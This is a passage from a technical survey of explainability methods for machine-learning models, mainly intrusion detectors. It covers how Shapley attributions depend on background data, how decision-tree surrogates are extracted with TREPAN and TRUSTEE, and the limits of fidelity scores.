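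Conditional values are also hard to estimate in practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so a program has to estimate it for each coalition. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, if each flow in a dataset has a unique duration, conditioning on the duration leaves a single record. The duration then appears to determine the score completely, even if the detector ignores it.

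According to Sarpong and Commey, the two kinds of Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. A report that gives "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the value function is therefore incomplete. The rest of this discussion uses interventional values, KernelSHAP's default.

### Two worked examples

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and suppose an analyst wants to explain the output of 1 at the input (1, 1). There are four coalitions, so the calculation fits in a table, where each row uses a single background record.

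| Background record | Neither known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With (0, 0) as the background, the output rises only once both features have been restored to their input values. Each feature is restored second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. With (1, 0), x₁ already has the value 1 in the background, so restoring it changes nothing and x₂ gets all the credit. The model, the input and the output are the same in both rows, and both calculations are exact.

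The attribution for a larger background dataset is the average of the attributions for its individual records, because v is an average over records. If half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), the credits are 0.25 and 0.75, which neither record gives on its own.

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, adding feature j to any coalition replaces its background mean μ_j with x_j. The change is the same whatever else is in the coalition, so

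$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j).$$

The sign therefore depends on whether x_j is above or below the background mean. Suppose a detector adds 0.01 to its score for each packet, and a flow has 40 packets. If background flows average 20 packets, the packet count gets a credit of +0.2. If they average 100, because the analyst took them from a network with busy file servers, the credit is −0.6. The same packet count looks suspicious in the first explanation and reassuring in the second.

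Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, compared two backgrounds for a model that adds up four inputs. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), a background of zeros gave credits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A background of 100 records drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 gave −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Every sign changed, and the first feature went from the smallest credit to the largest in absolute size. With unlimited records from the same range, the credits would be exactly −4, −3, −2 and −1, so the small deviations are sampling noise, while the sign changes come from the choice of background.

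Integrated gradients involve the same choice, because their straight-line path to the input has to start at some baseline. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, and the baseline (1, 0) gives 0 and 1, the same as Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison in which a baseline of zeros and a baseline of feature means gave opposite signs for most features. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to make the choice less arbitrary. One of them, Expected Gradients, averages over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. This reduces dependence on any single baseline, but the average still depends on which data are used.

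### Random coalitions and random records

Computing exact Shapley values for d features requires evaluating 2^d coalitions, so most programs use a sample. KernelSHAP picks a coalition size s between 1 and d − 1, with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), then picks a coalition of that size at random. This favours very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features, about 32% of draws have one known feature or one missing feature, and fewer than 4% have exactly eight known features. KernelSHAP runs the model on each coalition and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with one coefficient for each feature. It computes the outputs for the empty and full coalitions separately and forces the regression to match them exactly.

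If the sampling limit covers all 2^d − 2 remaining coalitions, KernelSHAP evaluates every one, so this step involves no randomness. This is practical for ten features, which need 1,022 coalitions, but sixteen features need 65,534.

Sampling the background data is a separate source of randomness. Each coalition needs one model run per background record, so explaining a single prediction with 1,024 coalitions and 100 records takes about 100,000 runs. To reduce the number of runs, analysts usually draw a small sample of the training data. In the x₁x₂ example, an analyst who drew just one record from the mixed background would report either (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1), depending on which record was drawn, even though the program ran every coalition.

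Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, made an early attempt to measure this effect. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions and explained its predictions with DeepExplainer, a faster version of SHAP for neural networks. SHAP's documentation suggested 100 background records. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 different backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000. Going from 100 records to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the variable. (Sampling theory would predict a factor of about 10.)

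The rankings of variables improved less. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and measured the overlap between matching quarters, where 1 means they contain the same variables. The average overlap rose from 0.868 to 0.924. A stricter score, based on whether neighbouring variables kept their order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones. Yuan and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and advised analysts to use as large a background dataset as feasible.

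Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared variation from the explanation method with variation from training. In one set of runs they kept the trained model fixed and drew five different backgrounds. In the other they kept the explanation settings fixed and trained the model with five random seeds. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, with 100 background records in the main tests. For each prediction, they checked how often runs disagreed across the ten possible pairs.

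The figures below are for KernelSHAP with randomly drawn backgrounds and a fixed FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with only about 5% on German Credit and Diabetes. On the two large datasets, changing the background data caused more disagreement than retraining the model, while retraining generally caused more on the two small ones.

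Hwang and colleagues also used a common measure of stability, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions, and compared it with a benchmark for random variation. This measure detected almost none of the instability, and the share of pairs above the benchmark rounded to 0% on every dataset. When several features have similar attributions, small changes are enough to reorder them.

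Some of these reorderings hardly matter, since two features with attributions of 0.050 and 0.047 are about equally important. The changes were more serious for one German Credit applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with probability 0.94. The attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from 2nd to 11th, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant was an extreme case, and the median applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs. But a person who receives only one explanation can't tell whether its ranking is stable.

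Hwang and colleagues caution that their design doesn't fully separate randomness in the background sample from randomness in KernelSHAP's choice of coalitions, because the background seed didn't control the choice of coalitions. Their results with larger backgrounds still help to distinguish the two. On Diabetes, where KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, disagreement fell to practically zero when the background was the whole training set. On German Credit, with 16 features and a budget of 1,024 coalitions, top-three disagreement remained at about 9–13% for the neural networks under most sampling methods, even though the background no longer varied. The random choice of coalitions is the likely cause. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records reduced disagreement from 49% to 19%.

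Summarising the training data with k-means clustering, which groups similar records and uses one weighted representative of each group as background, also reduced variation between runs. However, the results often differed from those obtained with the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of explanations with k-means backgrounds differed from the full-background explanation in their top three features, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. The k-means runs agreed closely because they used much the same summary, but that summary defines a different v from the one defined by the full training set.

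### Is dependence on the background a defect?

Geada and colleagues consider it a disadvantage of SHAP that every attribution is a comparison with the background rather than with "true" exclusion of the feature. In their example, the model adds four inputs. A background of zeros gives credits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which match most people's idea of what each input contributes, whereas the negative credits from a different background seem to misdescribe a model that only adds. They acknowledge that choosing zeros required knowing how the model worked, which an analyst with an opaque model doesn't know.

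However, "true exclusion" is undefined for most models. For example, the function x₁x₂ has no value when x₁ is absent. Zero may not be a neutral substitute either, because the credit a feature receives can depend on where its scale starts. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to its score for each degree Celsius, and the temperature is 20 °C. With a background of zero, temperature receives a credit of 0.2. If an engineer rewrites the model to take kelvins and adjusts its constant so that every output stays the same, a background of zero gives a credit of about 2.93. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference.

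*The Explanation Game* (2019) takes the opposite position. It argues that an attribution answers a contrastive question ("why this output and not that one?") and that the analyst should choose the background to fit the question. In the x₁x₂ example, if someone asks why the output differs from that of a case with the same x₁, the record (1, 0) is the right background, and it is correct to give x₁ no credit. Sarpong and Commey agree that dependence on a baseline is not a failure in itself. They count it as one only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the single correct attribution.

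*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to loan decisions. In its illustration, using the training set as the background gave one feature of a rejected applicant a negative credit, as though it had made rejection less likely. Using similar applicants whom the model had accepted gave the same feature the largest credit towards rejection. Both attributions are valid, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to be accepted next time. On three public datasets, backgrounds of the second type also produced attributions that were better guides to reversing a decision, according to a score that Albini and colleagues designed for that purpose. The result therefore supports their choice of background only for explaining how to reverse a decision.

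The contrastive view is more convincing as an account of what SHAP computes, but it means analysts need to choose background data more carefully than they commonly do. An analyst who takes the first 100 training records because a tutorial did so has chosen a comparison without thinking about it. Even a well-chosen comparison does not remove the sampling noise that Hwang and colleagues measured, or the impossible inputs.

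Lee and colleagues state that the choice of reference data has "negligible impact" as long as its distribution matches the one the model was trained on. They were deciding whether to use the training set alone or the full dataset, including test records, and they argued for the claim without measuring the effect. The formula for linear models supports the claim, since two backgrounds with the same means give the same credits. A test by Geada and colleagues on California house prices also supports it. Random samples of the training data, k-means summaries and all 16,512 training records gave very similar attributions, while records generated to match the lowest price in the data gave very different ones, nearly all of them positive.

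*OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks that predict physical fields. Switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline hardly changed its faithfulness scores. But it scored the explanations for each baseline against a reference computed with that same baseline, so the scores could stay level even if the attributions changed.

Small background samples can also produce different explanations even when they are drawn from the same distribution. In the Give Me Some Credit experiment, all of the random backgrounds came from the same training set, but the leading feature still varied between backgrounds of 100 records.

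Intrusion detectors often fail to meet the condition in the claim, and Lee and colleagues say that they did not consider large shifts between distributions. Suppose a linear detector adds w to its score when a flow has the port category that was much rarer in WUSTL-IIoT-2021's attack traffic than in Edge-IIoTset's. For a flow without it, the credit is −w times the category's frequency in the background. For the same flow and detector, that credit is about 435 times as large with Edge-IIoTset's attack records as background as with WUSTL-IIoT-2021's.

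## Fitting a decision tree to a network's answers

Analysts can describe how a detector treats traffic in general by averaging local explanations over many inputs, or by using a global surrogate, a single model small enough to read. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, which puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the packet count at most 40?", until the input reaches a leaf that gives a label. Each path from the first test, the root, to a leaf is called a branch and works as an if-then rule.

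Most programs build trees greedily. CART, a standard algorithm, tries every feature and threshold at the root, keeps the split that best separates the labels, and repeats this on each side. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp_y², where p_y is the share of records with label y. With two labels, it is 0.5 when they are equally common and 0 when only one is present. The gain from a split is how much it lowers the average impurity.

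An analyst who fits a tree to the target model's outputs can add inputs from outside the dataset, because the model will label those too. Some extraction methods rely heavily on such inputs, and others use none.

### TREPAN: each feature drawn on its own

In ordinary tree fitting, every split divides the data, so the lower splits depend on very few records. With 303 patients and four levels of even splits, only about 19 patients reach each node. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* proposed querying the network to get more data. Their program, TREPAN, considers at least 1,000 inputs before it chooses a split. If fewer training examples reach the node, it generates the rest.

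To generate an input, TREPAN models the distribution of each feature separately, using frequency counts for categorical features and a smoothed curve for numeric ones. It then draws a value for each feature independently, subject to the tests on the path to the node. At a node for flows with more than 40 packets, for example, it draws the packet count from the part of its distribution above 40 and the total bytes from their whole distribution. The values can form unrealistic combinations, as in LIME's copies of tabular data.

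TREPAN expands the tree at the node where fidelity could improve most. It scores each node by multiplying the estimated share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs that the tree gets wrong. A node that receives 10% of inputs and gets 30% of them wrong scores 0.03, ahead of a node that receives 1% and gets them all wrong. A node becomes a leaf once queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same label. Craven and Shavlik also limited their trees to 15 internal nodes, so a tree could reach that limit before it captured rare behaviour.

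A test in TREPAN can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which can make the tree much smaller. A tree that tests one condition at a time needs 20 leaves to express "at least three of these five flags are set", while TREPAN can express it with one split.

| Dataset | Examples | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Accuracy of a C4.5 tree fitted to true labels | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
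|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees had 9 to 12 internal nodes on average and were more accurate than those built by C4.5, a conventional tree-fitting algorithm, on all four datasets. Craven and Shavlik describe them as close approximations of the networks. That seems generous for the promoter data, where the tree and the network disagreed on one in seven test examples.

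### Drawing from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate queries but try to preserve some of the relationships between features. Their program fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training data. The features are independent within each Gaussian, but the Gaussians have different centres. One Gaussian might represent short flows with few bytes and another long flows with many, so fewer queries combine a long flow with almost no bytes.

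At each node, the program draws n new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that node. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole input distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches it, each useful query takes about 1,000 draws. Bastani and colleagues avoid these discarded draws by sampling within the node's region. They choose a Gaussian according to how much probability it contributes to the region, then draw each feature from that Gaussian, truncated to the region.

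The extracted tree also provably converges to T*, the tree that the greedy procedure would build with unlimited draws from the fitted distribution P. With enough samples, the two trees will agree on as large a share of P as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that P is bounded and that no two candidate splits tie for the best.

This result covers only sampling noise. It concerns agreement on inputs drawn from P, and T* is not the target model. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and f outputs 1 when exactly one of them exceeds 0.5. A tree with three splits reproduces f exactly, but no single split has any gain, because both labels remain equally common on each side. The greedy procedure stops when the best gain is zero, so T* is a single leaf that is right half the time. The no-ties assumption excludes this exact case, but the example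 shows why Vidal and Ferry classify greedy tree fitting as a heuristic.

The variation from random sampling can shrink slowly as the sample grows. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, then counted how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. The share was 52% with 2,000 samples per estimate and 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, it was 22% and 25%.

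They compared their trees with CART trees fitted to the target model's outputs on the training data alone, and theirs had higher fidelity on all twelve additional problems. The margins varied. For a neural network trained on dermatology data, fidelity rose from 0.964 to 0.997, while for a random forest trained on breast cancer data it rose from 0.945 to 0.957. (These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect match.)

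Two trees with similar fidelity can behave very differently. In a workshop version, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used their own method and CART to extract 31-node trees from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their tree chose the same action as the controller in 86.8% of test cases, and the CART tree did so in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart themselves, their tree received a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller.

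The diabetes tree shows what a global surrogate can reveal. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it assigned a low risk to those with certain other diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nail. A physician said these diagnoses had no known link to diabetes, but suggested that such patients had probably seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. None of the features in that part of the tree were among the forest's 40 most influential, because the effect applied only to that group.

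The fidelity tests for both TREPAN and Bastani and colleagues' method used held-out records from the original data. They are good evidence that extra queries help on inputs like those records, but they don't measure how well the trees match the models they imitate on unusual combinations of features.

### TRUSTEE line by line

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, took a different approach with TRUSTEE, which extracts trees from models such as intrusion detectors. TRUSTEE generates no inputs. The analyst supplies a target model, a dataset and four settings, and the program then takes these steps (the line numbers are those of the published algorithm):

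1. It runs the target model on every record and stores the outputs as labels (line 2). The result is a labelled dataset D. It also starts an empty list of candidate trees (line 3).
2. It draws M records at random from D (line 6) and divides them into a training part and a test part (line 7).
3. It fits a CART tree to the training part (line 8).
4. It finds the test records on which the tree and the target model disagree (line 9), runs the target model on them again (line 10), and adds them to D (line 11).
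5. After N repetitions of steps 2 to 4, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity (line 13).
6. It prunes this tree to the k branches that cover the most records (line 14) and adds the result to the list (line 15).
7. After S repetitions of steps 2 to 6, it returns the candidate with the highest mean agreement with the others (lines 17 and 18). The agreement between two trees is how often they give the same output for the same input.

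Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with S = 10, N = 50, M = 30% of the dataset and k = 10. With these settings, the program fits 500 trees, prunes ten of them and compares 45 pairs. The example code for the released software, Trustee, uses the same S, N and M.

The repeated subsampling is meant to prevent overfitting. An unrestricted CART tree can match every output in its training data by memorising individual records, which makes it a poor explanation. Fitting each tree to only part of the data lets the program favour one that also matches the outputs for records it was not fitted to.

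### Where the inputs enter TRUSTEE

All the information that TRUSTEE gets from a deterministic target model comes from step 1. The records in step 4 are already in D with their correct labels, so running the model on them again returns the same labels. Adding them duplicates the difficult records, which makes them more likely to appear in later samples.

The step comes from imitation learning, where one program learns to act by copying another. It produces new inputs in that setting. If a student controller pushes the cart the wrong way, the cart moves into a position the teacher may never have reached, and the teacher's action there is new information. But a tree's mistake about a network flow doesn't change which flow comes next, so correcting a classifier this way only changes the weights on existing records.

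Those weights can still help. For a random forest that detects several types of attack, the correction step made the extracted tree about 20% smaller and raised its fidelity by 2–3%. Jacobs and colleagues found the step unnecessary for two detectors with much smaller trees.

The final comparison also uses only inputs from the dataset. Jacobs and colleagues warn that TRUSTEE could give a misleading explanation "because of the particular subset of data" used to train the final tree, and they added the outer loop (step 7) to reduce this risk. To test whether the loop was needed, they ran TRUSTEE 50 times on the random forest with S = 1, which turns the loop off. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80%. With the loop on, the program can reject such trees.

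This is a sensible precaution against an unlucky sample, but the dataset is also a sample of the traffic a detector could receive. Ten trees fitted to the WUSTL-IIoT-2021 records, which have no TCP flags, could agree perfectly without showing how a detector treats flags. Jacobs and colleagues say it is an open research problem to prove rigorously that an extracted model isn't misleading.

TRUSTEE accepts datasets other than the target model's training data, although Jacobs and colleagues recommend the training data for a basic analysis. An analyst with traffic from the deployment network could use that instead and might get a different tree for the same detector.

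### Tree size and fidelity

A larger tree can match the target model more closely, but it is harder to read. How much size matters depends on the shape of the target model's boundary. Suppose the target model f outputs 1 when x₂ exceeds x₁, with both features spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree must approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase. A staircase of equal steps with L leaves differs from f on 1/(2L) of the inputs.

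| Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |
| 500 | 99.9% |

A model that mostly applies thresholds to single features needs far fewer leaves. On test data, a tree with only three splits matched a network that identifies VPN traffic. By contrast, TRUSTEE's unpruned tree for the random forest had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

It isn't clear how large a decision tree can get before people can no longer read it. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on a 31-node tree, and most of them answered each question correctly. But they were specialists answering prepared questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well a busy security analyst would do with a tree of the same size.

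Earlier methods usually set a size limit before growing the tree. Jacobs and colleagues instead grow a large tree and then prune it. They argue that a tree with high fidelity can lose some in pruning and still be more faithful than one that started with less. In their comparison on the random forest, keeping the top k branches worked about as well as standard cost-complexity pruning. At fidelities of 0.9 or more, both did somewhat better than limiting the number of leaves in advance. The main advantage of top-k pruning is that the user directly controls how many rules to read.

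The loss can be modest even with a very small k. For a detector that scores how anomalous each packet is, cutting the tree to three branches reduced fidelity, measured as R², from 0.99 to 0.94. The loss was larger for the cart controller, where a 7-node tree earned a reward of 152.3, compared with 190.0 for the 31-node tree. The smaller tree's rule was to push right exactly when the pole's velocity was at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. Bastani and colleagues note that this rule is lopsided, and attribute the bias to simulations in which the cart first moved left, so states where it moved right were relatively unexplored.

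Top-k pruning ranks branches by the number of records they cover, so it removes rare behaviour first. Suppose a million flows include 500 that trigger an unusual rule in the detector. If ten other branches each cover more than 500 flows, TRUSTEE with k = 10 deletes the branch for that rule. At most 0.05% of the tree's outputs change, so the overall share that match the detector's would barely change. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the least-used branches often reflect overfitting and can be ignored. That may be true of many, but the number of records a branch covers doesn't show whether it reflects overfitting or a real response to a rare attack.

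The ranking also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. The random forest's test data contained as few as three records of one attack and as many as 680,000 of another. Jacobs and colleagues therefore balanced the training data by oversampling the rare classes, retrained the forest and then extracted the tree. Each of the 14 classes (13 attacks and benign traffic) then made up about 7% of the records, and the rarest attack had its own branch even at k = 3. With the original proportions, that branch would have been among the first removed.

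### Two features that always match

A small example shows how a tree fitted only to existing records can be wrong. Let f output 1 when x₁ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so x₂ has no effect. In every record, x₁ = x₂, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

At the root, the split "x₁ exceeds 0.5" reduces the impurity from 0.5 to 0. The split "x₂ exceeds 0.5" does the same, because the two features are identical in the data. The program must break the tie arbitrarily, for example by column order or at random. If it chooses x₂, the tree matches f on every record, including any held-out records from the same source.

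If x₁ and x₂ can vary independently, however, the possible inputs fill a square. The tree and f agree in the two quarters where both features are on the same side of 0.5, and disagree in the other two. Fidelity is therefore 100% on the data but 50% on the square.

None of TRUSTEE's safeguards can detect this error. The tree makes no mistakes on the test records, so the correction step adds nothing. The candidate trees agree on every record, even if five split on x₁ and five on x₂. If the program breaks ties by column order, all ten could split on x₂, and the explanation would look stable.

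The target model's accuracy wouldn't show which feature it uses either, because a model that uses x₂ would be just as accurate on this dataset as one that uses x₁. Vidal and Ferry describe this as the Rashomon effect, in which models with nearly identical performance rely on different features. An analyst therefore can't assume that the target model uses the more sensible feature.

The cart controller is a real example of nearly matching features. The simulation always starts from a similar position, so the cart's position and velocity are highly correlated. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the controller can use them interchangeably, and warn that it may fail if the starting position changes much. An attacker who sends many tiny packets could similarly break the usual link between packet count and total bytes.

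### What generated queries repair, and what they cost

Generated queries can break the tie. If x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently and uniformly, splitting on x₁ still has a gain of 0.5, while splitting on x₂ has none. Only queries with x₁ and x₂ on opposite sides of 0.5 can expose the error, and the table gives their share for each source. The shares for the mixtures are calculated for equally weighted Gaussians spaced evenly along the line x₁ = x₂, each with the same spread as its own stretch of the data.

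| Source of queries | Share that can expose the error |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset (TRUSTEE) | 0% |
| Each feature drawn on its own (TREPAN) | 50% |
| Points spread evenly over the full range of every feature (GLEAMS) | 50% |
| Fitted mixture of two Gaussians | 8% |
| Fitted mixture of ten Gaussians | 1.6% |

The mixture with ten Gaussians describes the data better than the mixture with two, but it produces fewer queries that separate the features. About 16 of 1,000 queries would still separate them, which should normally be enough to favour x₁. A perfect model of the data would produce no such queries. Bastani and colleagues suggest more expressive input distributions for future work. These would make the queries more realistic but less useful for telling apart features that always occur together.

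Drawing each feature independently produces many unrealistic queries. Suppose a dataset has ten pairs of yes-or-no features, the two features in each pair always match, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. On average, only one in 1,024 independently drawn queries matches in all ten pairs. The rest are combinations that never occur in the data.

A small tree has few splits, and unrealistic queries can use them up. Suppose a network f follows the rule "x₁ exceeds 0.5" when x₁ and x₂ are within 0.1 of each other, and "x₂ exceeds 0.3" everywhere else. All real records have x₁ = x₂, so the second rule never affects them. But if queries are spread evenly over the unit square, 81% of them fall under the second rule. A tree with one split would then split on x₂ at about 0.3. It would match f on about 96% of the queries but only 80% of the real records. A one-split tree fitted to the records would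 match f on all of them.

Evenly spread points also become sparser as the number of features grows. Visani and colleagues found that their surrogate, GLEAMS, performed worse on datasets with more features. They measured how well its attributions ranked features by their effect on the model within each cell, where 1 is a perfect match. For a neural network, the score was 0.77 on wine data but −0.19 on house sales data and 0.01 on medical data, which have more features. They expect more queries to help, but list the number of queries as a limitation of the method. The random forest intrusion detector used 78 features. Halving each feature's range would give about 3 × 10²³ cells, too many to put a point in each with any practical number of queries.

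Knowledge of the subject can reduce the number of unrealistic queries. Jacobs and colleagues point out that network protocols behave in known or well-documented ways, so it is generally feasible to produce meaningful inputs outside the original distribution. An analyst could, for instance, run an attack tool with different settings, record the resulting flows and add them to the dataset that TRUSTEE uses. The features would then vary realistically, but only in the ways the analyst thought to try.

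## What a fidelity score measures

Most surrogates come with a fidelity score, which measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's on a particular set of inputs. A high score does not prove that the surrogate explains the target model. Any further conclusion depends on how the analyst calculated the score and where the inputs came from.

### Scores for labels and scores for numbers

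The simplest measure of fidelity for a classifier is agreement, the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the target model give the same label. Agreement can be high even when the surrogate fails completely on a rare label. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 network flows as attacks, and a surrogate labels every flow benign. They agree on 99% of flows, although the surrogate reproduces none of the detector's alarms.

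Jacobs and colleagues use the F1 score instead and treat the target model's labels as correct. For the label "attack", precision is the share of the surrogate's alarms that the target model also raised, and recall is the share of the target model's alarms that the surrogate reproduced. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The all-benign surrogate has an F1 of 0 for attacks and 0.995 for benign flows, so its average is about 0.50. But if the analyst weights the two labels by how often they occur, the average rises to 0.985. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports how it was averaged.

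For models that output numbers, Jacobs and colleagues use R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the variance of the target model's outputs on the chosen inputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the target model's average on those inputs scores 0. Because the variance depends on the inputs, the same errors can produce different scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives an R² of 0.9 if the variance is 0.1, but only 0.5 if it is 0.02.

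A surrogate with a high R² can also make errors that matter. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra queried 32 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients and wrote a formula imitating each one. The formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 overall and 0.941 for the neural networks. For the neural networks, the average error was 0.269 in log-odds, enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 57% or 43%.

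Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of the models. One type of flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. If a model's log-odds have a variance of 2, a surrogate that missed such a flaw in 6% of patients but was otherwise perfect would still score 0.97. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws, but it reported them separately from the formulas. A high score also doesn't make a surrogate readable, since the formulas had a median of 128 terms.

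Vidal and Ferry distinguish empirical fidelity, which an analyst measures on a finite set of points, from functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the target model give the same output for every input in the domain of interest. An analyst could establish equivalence for the 16-feature traffic detector by trying every possible input. Trying every input is impossible for a network that reads 784 bytes, which has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs.

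### A perfect score on VPN traffic

Jacobs and colleagues studied a network of that size, a published convolutional network that labels traffic as VPN or non-VPN. (A virtual private network, or VPN, sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel.) The network takes the first 784 bytes of each recorded session as a 28 × 28 image. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both labels.

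TRUSTEE extracted a tree with only three splits from this network. The tree gave the same label as the network on every one of the original study's test cases, for a fidelity of 1. Each split compared a single byte with a threshold. The bytes were 49, 43 and 47, counting from zero.

Jacobs and colleagues then looked up what those bytes contained. The first 40 bytes of each sample are metadata from the recording software. An Ethernet header comes next in non-VPN samples, but about 90% of VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so their IP header starts there instead. As a result, the same byte position has a different meaning in the two classes. For example, byte 49 is the protocol number in most VPN samples (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) and the fourth byte of the sending machine's hardware address in non-VPN samples.

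The tree's first split tests whether byte 49 is at most 17, which separates almost all the samples. The non-VPN exceptions came from two machines whose addresses happened to have 13 and 2 in that position. The other two splits correct the few remaining errors, using bytes with the same kind of mismatch. All three splits are shortcuts that come from how people made the recordings and have nothing to do with VPNs.

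To test whether the network relied on these bytes, Jacobs and colleagues changed them in the VPN samples to imitate random non-VPN samples. If the network worked like the tree, it would now mislabel every VPN sample. They also tried changing longer ranges of bytes.

| Bytes changed | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
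| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

These scores compare the network's labels with the true ones, so they measure accuracy, not fidelity. Changing the three bytes had no visible effect on the network, although it would change the tree's label for every VPN sample. The tree's fidelity must therefore have been very low on the altered VPN samples, despite being perfect on the original test cases.

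This can happen with a simple voting rule. Suppose a network checks eleven header bytes and outputs "VPN" if at least six of them look like bytes from a VPN recording. In the original data, all eleven always agree, so a tree that tests any one of them matches the network perfectly. Changing three bytes in a VPN recording leaves eight votes for "VPN", so the network's output stays the same, but a tree that tests one of those three changes its label. This imaginary network uses the three bytes but doesn't need them. The experiment likewise shows that the real network didn't need bytes 43, 47 and 49, but not that it ignored them.

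Language models can also produce similar outputs for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a median agreement of 0.719 between models' outputs but only 0.168 between the effects of deleting single words.

Although the tree was a poor guide to which bytes the network needed, it helped Jacobs and colleagues find a problem with the dataset. They looked up the three bytes it used and discovered the missing Ethernet headers. This suggested that the network had many similar shortcuts available, which they tested by changing whole ranges of bytes. When they altered the first 128 bytes, about 16% of the input, the network's F1 dropped to 0.398 and its average recall was 0.555, close to the 0.5 that a classifier gets by giving every sample the same label. Some of this decline may have occurred because the altered samples were unlike anything in the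 training data. But accuracy fell further as they changed more of the early bytes, which is good evidence that the network relied mainly on the beginning of each recording.

### How much a clean test rules out

A perfect score on a finite test is also compatible with some disagreement on inputs of the same kind. Suppose the surrogate and the target model disagree on a share p of the inputs from some distribution, and an analyst tests n independent inputs from it. The probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

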